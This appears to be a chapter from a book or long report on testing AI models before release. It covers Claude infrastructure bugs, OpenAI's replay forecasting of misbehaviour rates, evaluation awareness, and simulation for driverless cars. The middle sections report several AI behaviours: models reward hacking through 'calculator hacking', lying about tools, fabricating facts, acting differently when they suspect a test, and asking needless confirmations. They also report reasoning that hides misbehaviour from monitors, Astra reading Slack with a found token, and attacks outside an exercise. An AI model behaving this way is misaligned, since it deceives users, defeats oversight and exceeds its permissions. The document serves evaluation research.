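Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims to give users the same quality on all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the software that runs the models.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming feature that would accept much longer inputs. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during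 this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that used Google's chips. The error occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault appeared at about the same time, when Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses each word. This code first finds the most probable words, using a fast approximate method that returned completely wrong words under certain conditions. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for another problem happened to hide these errors. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault then came and went depending on how many requests were batched together and on other unrelated conditions. The same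 prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and engineers made spot checks and gave changes to a small group first. These checks did not stop any of the three faults. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". An agent that makes a syntax error may notice and repair it, and will then pass a test that scores only the finished program.

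The small share of affected requests also made the routing error hard to measure. Suppose that requests sent to the wrong server failed 20 percentage points more often than others (an invented figure). With 0.8% of requests affected, an overall pass rate of 95% would fall by only 0.16 points. Detecting that drop would take about 230,000 runs before the change and the same number after it, according to Bhardwaj's formula from the previous section. With 16% affected, the pass rate would fall by 3.2 points, and about 740 runs in each period would be enough. Both estimates hold only if the test requests pass through the faulty routing. If the team sends them straight to a correctly configured server, no number of runs will reveal the error.

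Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. The Decoder reported that by late August developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, its staff did not immediately link them to that day's traffic change.

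Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. To reproduce an intermittent fault, an engineer needs the request that failed, and preferably a record of which server handled it, but a post saying that Claude has become worse includes neither. Anthropic did not propose to relax the rules, which protect users, but promised better tools for investigating feedback within them.

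The routing error lasted from 5 August to 4 September on Anthropic's own service, and the repair did not reach all of Amazon's service until 18 September. Anthropic removed the faulty configuration on 2 September. It reversed the word-choice change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and did the same for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing user reports that matched the fault. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

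Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguished working software from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also added a check for out-of-place characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who noted "the apparent absence of unit tests" and complained that the remedies just relied more on evaluations. His criticism is a good one for the word-choice fault, because a small test can compare the approximate method's list of words with the exact one without anyone judging whole answers. But the approximate method gave correct results on ordinary processors, so the test would have to run on Google's chips with realistic batch sizes. It also would not have found the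 routing error.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later, Claude Code users had about seven weeks of trouble from three unrelated changes. Anthropic gives these dates and symptoms:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Users affected | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Those who kept the default setting | Less intelligent answers |
| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | Those who resumed a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
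| Prompt line limiting length | 16 to 20 April | Users of the three main models | Worse code |

Anthropic's tests had shown that the lower effort setting slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened delays on most tasks, and the company judged this a good tradeoff. It announced the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default. The mistake was in the company's judgement, not its tests, because many users cared more about intelligence than speed.

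The caching bug came from an attempt to save users money. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. It also stores processed text in a cache, which expires when a session is idle, and a user who returns later has to pay to process the text again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that, in an extreme case, a user returning to a session of 900,000 tokens could spend a significant part of their usage allowance on the next message (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour. The bug made Claude Code keep deleting it at every later turn. This also kept invalidating the cache, which is probably why some users ran through their allowances faster than before.

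The faulty code passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions, and an internal experiment made it harder still to find. The team needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the same code with access to all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

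The prompt line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After the complaints, the team ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes the result less likely to be due to chance. Anthropic removed the line in its next release.

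Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, and again could not at first distinguish them from normal variation. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The company says that users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible. The developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the complaints had been right, but that the faults were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves.

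Because the changes overlapped, they looked like a vague, general decline. A developer who kept the default setting and worked without long breaks would have seen worse answers from 4 March until 7 April. A colleague who had chosen high effort himself would have noticed nothing until 26 March, when Claude began to lose track of its work after his lunch break. A third person with both problems would have found Claude still forgetful after Anthropic restored the effort setting, and might have concluded that effort had never been the cause. All three would have had a few normal days after 10 April, before the prompt line arrived together with a new model. A count of complaints that Claude had become worse would not have matched the dates of any one change.

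Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the exact public version. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and still tests prompt lines individually. Changes that might reduce a model's intelligence also get a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

### Which faults a larger suite would have caught

Checks missed these faults for four different reasons, and adding cases to the suite helps with only some of them.

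| Reason | Example | Would a larger suite have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had written the test | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Only with cases designed for sycophancy |
| The test was too coarse | The prompt line's 3% cost | Yes |
| The signal pointed the wrong way | User approval in GPT-4o's trial | No |
| The test setting differed from the product | Claude's routing error | No, unless the tests ran on the live service |

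The prompt line is the clearest example of a larger suite succeeding, because a broader set of evaluations found the problem. The set's coverage probably mattered as much as its size. Only one of the broader evaluations showed the drop, so running the original ones many more times might have found nothing.

A few hundred conversations designed to invite flattery might have revealed the change in sycophancy, which another thousand mathematics questions would not have done. OpenAI would also have had to treat a poor result as a reason to stop the release. At the time it had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress, not to block launches. If it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, it might still have released the model because the trial results were good, as it did despite the testers' doubts.

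A misleading signal is more dangerous than a missing test because it gives developers a reason to release the model. To correct it, they have to measure something that flattery does not improve, such as whether the model points out a serious flaw in a user's plan.

Tests missed the caching bug for two of these reasons. No test had reproduced a session with an hour's pause, and adding one might not have exposed the bug, because the display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Few people would think to test that pause in a version of the product where the bug could appear, but users create those conditions when they return to a session after a long break, such as lunch. This is one reason developers also replay recorded sessions through a candidate.

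## Replaying real conversations through a new model

Replaying recorded conversations through a candidate model puts it in situations that no tester would have thought to write down. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method of using replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

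### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has seven steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
3. Have the candidate write the next reply.
4. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
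5. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions for the graders that count each kind.
6. Treat the share of replies that the graders flag as the forecast for the released model.
7. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

For the heater shop, one test case might be the argument about a refund, ending just after the customer says the product "smells a bit hot". The assistant with the shortened prompt then writes its own answer in place of the old assistant's.

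The last step is the main difference between replay and a regression suite, whose pass rate is a poor guide to real use. Replay forecasts a rate, such as 15 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate in real use can show that the forecast was wrong.

Williams and colleagues studied four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from other companies' apps, so the results may not hold for those.

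For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work.

The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the results, and it finalized them after the model's release. It publicly registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

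### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether replay could predict if the rate of each problem would rise or fall. They compared it with OpenAI's usual hard prompts, real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The comparison covers the nine kinds of prohibited content for which OpenAI had them. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of these (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%).

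The gap is large, but it rests on only 13 cases, nine of them from the retrospective releases. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the prompts did not predict a direction of change. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

Replay also predicted the rates themselves fairly well. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting about 15 or 7 cases when the real number is 10.

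These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A forecast that each rate would stay the same would therefore also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were very good and others were badly wrong. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies:

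| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the "same rate as last time" forecast, but the data did not support it. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replay 66% of the time.

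Replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. That is encouraging, since a developer mostly needs warning of large changes. But before release, the developer can only use the forecasts to judge which rates will change. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5. Five had the direction right, while the other three predicted falls in harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, all of which rose.

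Replay gave better estimates than the hard prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team does not count this as confirmation because it found and corrected an error after seeing the results. The error had made the hard prompts look worse, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.006. The hard prompts were also a weak baseline, because the team converted their scores into rates by fitting a line for each category to only three earlier models.

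Replaying the old model as well as the new one can improve the forecasts. If the replay exaggerates a fault in both, the exaggeration largely cancels out of the comparison. OpenAI did this for a later model, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) The replay predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged the increase acceptable and released the model.

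OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. Forecasts that nobody can check lose much of their advantage over ordinary test scores, so a developer that improves its replay software should keep the old version running until it can compare the forecasts with the actual results.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

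The worst forecast concerned a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information. The arithmetic might be right, but a user would think the answer came from a source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

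Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking is the only new kind of misalignment they know of in these ChatGPT releases, so their evidence of success is limited to one fairly common fault, found in hindsight. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. They conclude that no new fault occurred more than about three times per 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

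Finding a fault is easier than predicting its rate. Replay forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Replay had predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

A forecast can go wrong because the replay software differs from the live service, or because users of the new model send different messages. To separate these causes, the team waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on its own conversations. Any difference between the replayed rate and the real rate had to come from the software. The team also replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed how much the change in messages mattered.

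These errors can partly cancel, as an invented example shows. Suppose a released model commits some fault 30 times per 100,000 replies. Replayed on its own conversations, it commits the fault only 10 times per 100,000, so the software reduces the estimate to a third of the true rate. On the older conversations, the replayed rate is 15, because those users happened to invite the fault more often. The forecast is therefore 15, half the true rate.

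For GPT-5.4, the software caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects it generated replies with a different system from the one that serves users, and says it has since fixed this. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations for the GPT-5.6 card, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

This is good news for forecasting, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But a replay run on separate servers will miss faults in the live servers, such as Anthropic's routing error.

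User behaviour still affects how often a model misbehaves. The typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those weeks. The team sampled conversations from long periods and now thinks the most recent ones would probably have given better forecasts.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

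Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Replay should reduce this problem because it uses real conversations.

Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how somebody will grade or supervise the answer.

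| Measure | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The ordinary tests ranged from mathematics competitions to scenarios that give a model an incentive to deceive its developers. Their format often made it clear that they were tests, as with exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Some real conversations also looked like tests, mostly because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

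Replay was slightly lower than real use on all three measures. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because models tend to suspect they are being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly.

The high figures in the top row show that the model can spot a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about this while it worked. On SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems, the separate copy classified every transcript as a test, but the monitor found metagaming in only 29% of them. The replay was also an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new candidate has to continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that they aren't its own.

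There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI has written that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had linked to suspicion of being tested. The model then mentioned a test in between 0 and 40% of cases, down from 80%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Anthropic intervened in the model, though suppressing these features may have had other effects too.

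Evaluation awareness can also grow during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an early and a late version of a model from the same training run. The early version showed awareness in 2% of cases and the late version in 20.6%.

Suspecting that an environment is fake can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. The model attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that nothing was real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.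 The institute has not yet determined whether that was the reason.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. When a model often mentions being in a test, developers have more reason to use replay alongside invented scenarios.

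### Replaying the work of an agent

An ordinary chatbot answers with text, so a developer can replay the conversation and stop once the new model replies. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services before it answers, and each result affects what it does next.

Suppose an agent fixed a failing test last Tuesday. To replay the task, a developer needs the code as it was before the fix, along with every database and service the agent used. Much of this will have changed. Giving the candidate model access to the live systems would make the replay realistic, but the model might then delete data or leak a password, which is the kind of behavior the developer is trying to detect before release.

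Williams and colleagues' solution is to have another model imitate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, the second model returns what the tool would probably have returned. It has four aids:

- the record of the original run, so that it can give the same result when the candidate makes the same call;
- a copy of the code from the time of the task, in which it can actually run commands;
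- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to some network services.

The team tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents running GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was the candidate model. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools and also acted as the judge, which read a real run and a replayed run in random order and tried to pick the real one. The judge mistook the replay for the real run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

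A realistic tool result can still be wrong. If the simulated tool reports that all tests passed when the real ones would have failed, the judge may not flag it, but the replay can't show whether the candidate would have hidden the failure. A better check is to replay a model on its own tasks and compare its rate of misbehaviour in the replay with the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the two rates were about the same, allowing for sampling error.

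OpenAI later used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor rated each run for severity, with level 3 meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at this level or above and Sol received 73. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

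The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two models never failed on the same task, McNemar's test gives (73 − 34)² / (73 + 34) = 14.2, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Any overlap in the failed tasks would make the figure higher.

But Astra may not be twice as safe as Sol. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Part of the drop in flags may therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

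Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, picked Astra's replayed run as the real one 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain the difference, though unstated awareness still could.

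### Replay by outsiders

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own method on private data. Outsiders can't repeat these tests, but they can replay public conversations, such as the million from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error in the predicted rates was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. This is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two or three years old and many were very short.

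*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined more closely where the public data fail. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour than for the rest. These six mostly concern agents, such as lying about tools, and WildChat contains few such conversations. Outsiders also can't normally see a model's raw reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and the effect was greatest for answers that concealed uncertainty.

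Companies can't share their users' conversations with each other, but public data allow comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating invented test scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. This is odd, because Petri tests for serious misconduct and WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case we can learn little from either ranking about rare and serious ones. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

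### What replay leaves out

Replay requires conversations from an earlier release. A company launching its first product has none, and public conversations may be nothing like what its customers will write. An established company has a similar problem when it adds a new ability. If the old assistant could not make payments, its conversations will contain almost no payment requests, so replaying them will barely test how the new model handles payments.

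Replays can also miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily.

Developers can improve their chances of finding a rare failure by sampling more heavily where they expect it, then correcting for the oversampling when they estimate the overall rate. Suppose the failure happens only in conversations about medicines, which make up one in 1,000. A million of those conversations should contain about 100 failures, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the rate for all traffic. OpenAI has described a tool called LASER that helps find conversations worth examining in this way. But developers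 have to know roughly where to look, and they become even less likely to find failures elsewhere. A later section covers what testers can conclude when they see no failures.

A replay also ends after one reply, so it can't show how people respond to the candidate model. With a suitable grader, it could have measured GPT-4o's flattery before the April 2025 release without relying on whether users liked it, but it could not have shown how talking to a flattering model every day for a month affects someone. Williams and colleagues tried replaying several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but their graders judged single replies, not harm that builds up over time. OpenAI tests longer conversations with simulated users, but it deliberately makes these conversations difficult, so the results don't show how often problems occur in normal use.

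The user's next message in the recording was a response to the old model, so it may make no sense after the new model's reply. Developers of driverless cars have the same problem when a new version brakes earlier than the old one did and the recorded traffic carries on as before. They therefore also use closed-loop simulators, where other road users react to what the car does.

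## Simulated worlds for driverless cars and other agents

A recorded drive is a fair test of new driving software only while that software drives the way the old version did. Suppose the test car held a steady 15 metres per second in the recording, with another car 20 metres behind it, and the new software slows it to 10. The car behind keeps to its recorded speed and hits the test car in about four seconds, where a real driver would have braked. *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022) uses a similar example to explain the limits of recorded traffic. According to earlier work cited in *NuPlan* (2021), the vast majority of interventions in simulations of this kind happen because the other vehicles can't react.

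Recorded traffic can also make a test too easy. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the old version merge, that driver will slow down again in the replay, however badly the new version merges.

### Traffic that reacts

A closed-loop simulator generates what the car's sensors would pick up, and the driving software chooses how to steer and brake. The simulator then moves the car, the other road users respond, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

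The simplest simulated drivers follow a formula. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes a public test for driving software, uses a formula that keeps each car in the centre of its lane and adjusts its speed to surrounding traffic. The test's simulated pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because the behaviour of real ones is often uncooperative and hard to model. This is a serious gap, since a car can easily kill a pedestrian or cyclist.

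Reactive traffic also introduces its own errors. If a simulated driver causes a crash by doing something no person would do, the test wrongly counts the crash as the software's failure. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) therefore trains its software with reactive traffic but tests it with recorded traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) also keeps recorded traffic, because it is realistic and repeatable, and simulates only what the test car's sensors pick up.

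How a test is scored can matter more than whether its traffic reacts. *NAVSIM* (2024) checked how well simple tests on recordings agreed with closed-loop results. Scores based on the distance between the software's planned path and the recorded one agreed poorly, while a score that combined measures such as safety and progress agreed much better. Making the closed-loop traffic reactive had little effect on the agreement. Recorded traffic is therefore good enough for some tests, but it becomes less useful the longer the new software drives differently from the old.

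### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies heavily on closed-loop simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three systems that the company develops from one large model:

- **The driver** combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar, predicts what other road users will do, and plans a path. A separate program in the car checks each path before the car follows it.
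- **The simulator** generates roads, traffic and sensor data for the driver to respond to.
- **The critic** examines both real and simulated driving for bad behaviour, from breaking traffic laws to uncomfortable braking.

For each of these, Waymo first trains a version too large for routine use, and then trains a smaller one to imitate it.

Waymo's driver, simulator and critic work together in two loops. In the first, the driver practises in the simulator, and training rewards or penalises its actions. The second starts on the road, where the critic flags poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driver on them and tests the result in the simulator, where the critic checks the fix. The company releases the new version only if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

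According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the critic examines millions of road miles each week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles. No human staff could review that much driving. Waymo argues that without a good critic, the driver would risk "grading its own homework".

That risk remains when the driver and the critic come from the same model. If the shared model tends to mistake a person lying in the road for a bag of rubbish, the driver might run over the person, the simulator might never generate such a scene correctly, and the critic might miss the error. Waymo has some protection because the check in the car uses fixed limits from physics and traffic law, people review difficult cases, and passengers and local residents report problems. But a check that relies on the same mistaken identification could also fail, so agreement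 between the driver and the critic is weaker evidence than agreement between two systems that different teams built from different data.

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates the simulated surroundings. A world model is a learned system that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the car's own actions. Waymo built this one on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it in three ways:

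- They can change how the car drives, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead at a point where it gave way.
- They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall, or ask for an entirely new scene.

The first kind of control solves a problem with older simulators that rebuild a scene from recorded images. If the new software takes a very different route from the recorded one, those simulators have no images of what the car would see, and the picture breaks down. A generative model fills in the missing parts, but they are guesses. Waymo can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar data. Its demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way across the road.

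Waymo also has older ways of creating hazards. Waymo (2022) described staging them on a closed track, for example by having a pedestrian break away from a group into the car's path. Engineers record the scene and vary the speeds and positions in simulation to make a collision more likely. The simulation therefore starts from a real event, unlike a scene generated from a written description.

### Making rare failures common

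Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles, according to *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025). A simulator that reproduced ordinary traffic faithfully would therefore spend nearly all its time on uneventful trips. Importance sampling avoids this by having the tester oversample dangerous conditions and then correct for the oversampling, as in the earlier example of conversations about medicines.

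Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. The tester draws N situations from q and calculates:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q is the weight, so a situation that the tester has made 100 times more common counts for one hundredth as much.

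Suppose a car crashes only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van while low sun is blinding the camera. Each condition occurs on one trip in 1,000, independently of the other, so the car crashes once in a million trips. The tester makes each condition occur in one run in ten:

| | Ordinary simulation | Altered simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each condition | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
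| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Runs needed | 100 million | 10,000 |

The last row comes from a formula in O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. To estimate a small failure rate r with a relative error of e, a tester needs about 1/(r × e²) ordinary runs. For one in a million and an error of 10%, that is 1/(0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million. In the altered simulation the crash rate is one in 100, so 10,000 runs are enough. They should produce about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, which is again one in a million. (An error of 10% here means that the estimate will be within 10% of the true rate about two times in three.)

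The 10,000-fold increase in the example is a best case, because the tester knew exactly what caused the crash and every crash had the same weight. O'Kelly and colleagues had to search for dangerous conditions automatically, on a simulated stretch of Californian highway with five other cars. Their method learned to box in the test car and to make the cars behind it drive about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, which is a useful increase but a far smaller one.

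The method fails badly if q gives too little probability to a dangerous region. Suppose the car also crashes once in a million trips because a mattress falls off a truck, and the altered simulation includes this only once in ten million runs. The true crash rate is then two in a million. But 10,000 runs have only a 0.1% chance of including the mattress, so the tester will almost certainly report one in a million, with an apparent error of about 10%. If the mattress does turn up, its weight is 10, and the estimate jumps to about 1,000 in a million. If q gives mattresses zero probability, the estimate will stay near one in a million however many runs the tester does.

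*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proved that this can happen without any warning in the data. In its mathematical example, there are two dangerous regions and the sampler concentrates on one. The estimate settles well below the true value while the usual measure of error looks fine. This may have happened in the highway study, where importance sampling gave lower estimates than ordinary sampling in nearly all of O'Kelly and colleagues' comparisons, in one case 19 dangerous events per 100,000 drives against 43. The comparisons overlap, so the difference could be chance, but a missed region would produce the same pattern.

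*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Waymo, tries to reduce the problem. The researchers started with 44,911 short recorded drives and looked for the 1% that led to near-accidents in simulation. Their method simulates a few drives, uses the results to predict the risk of similar ones, and then chooses the drives that would most reduce the uncertainty about the overall rate. Where it can, it uses rough simulations that take less computing. Limited to about 2,250 full simulations for the final sample, it found 51% of the near-accidents, while random sampling found 5%. The search method from the highway study found 10%, because it kept returning to some kinds of failure and neglected others. The new method still missed nearly half of the near-accidents, even though they were 10,000 times more common than the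 crash in the worked example.

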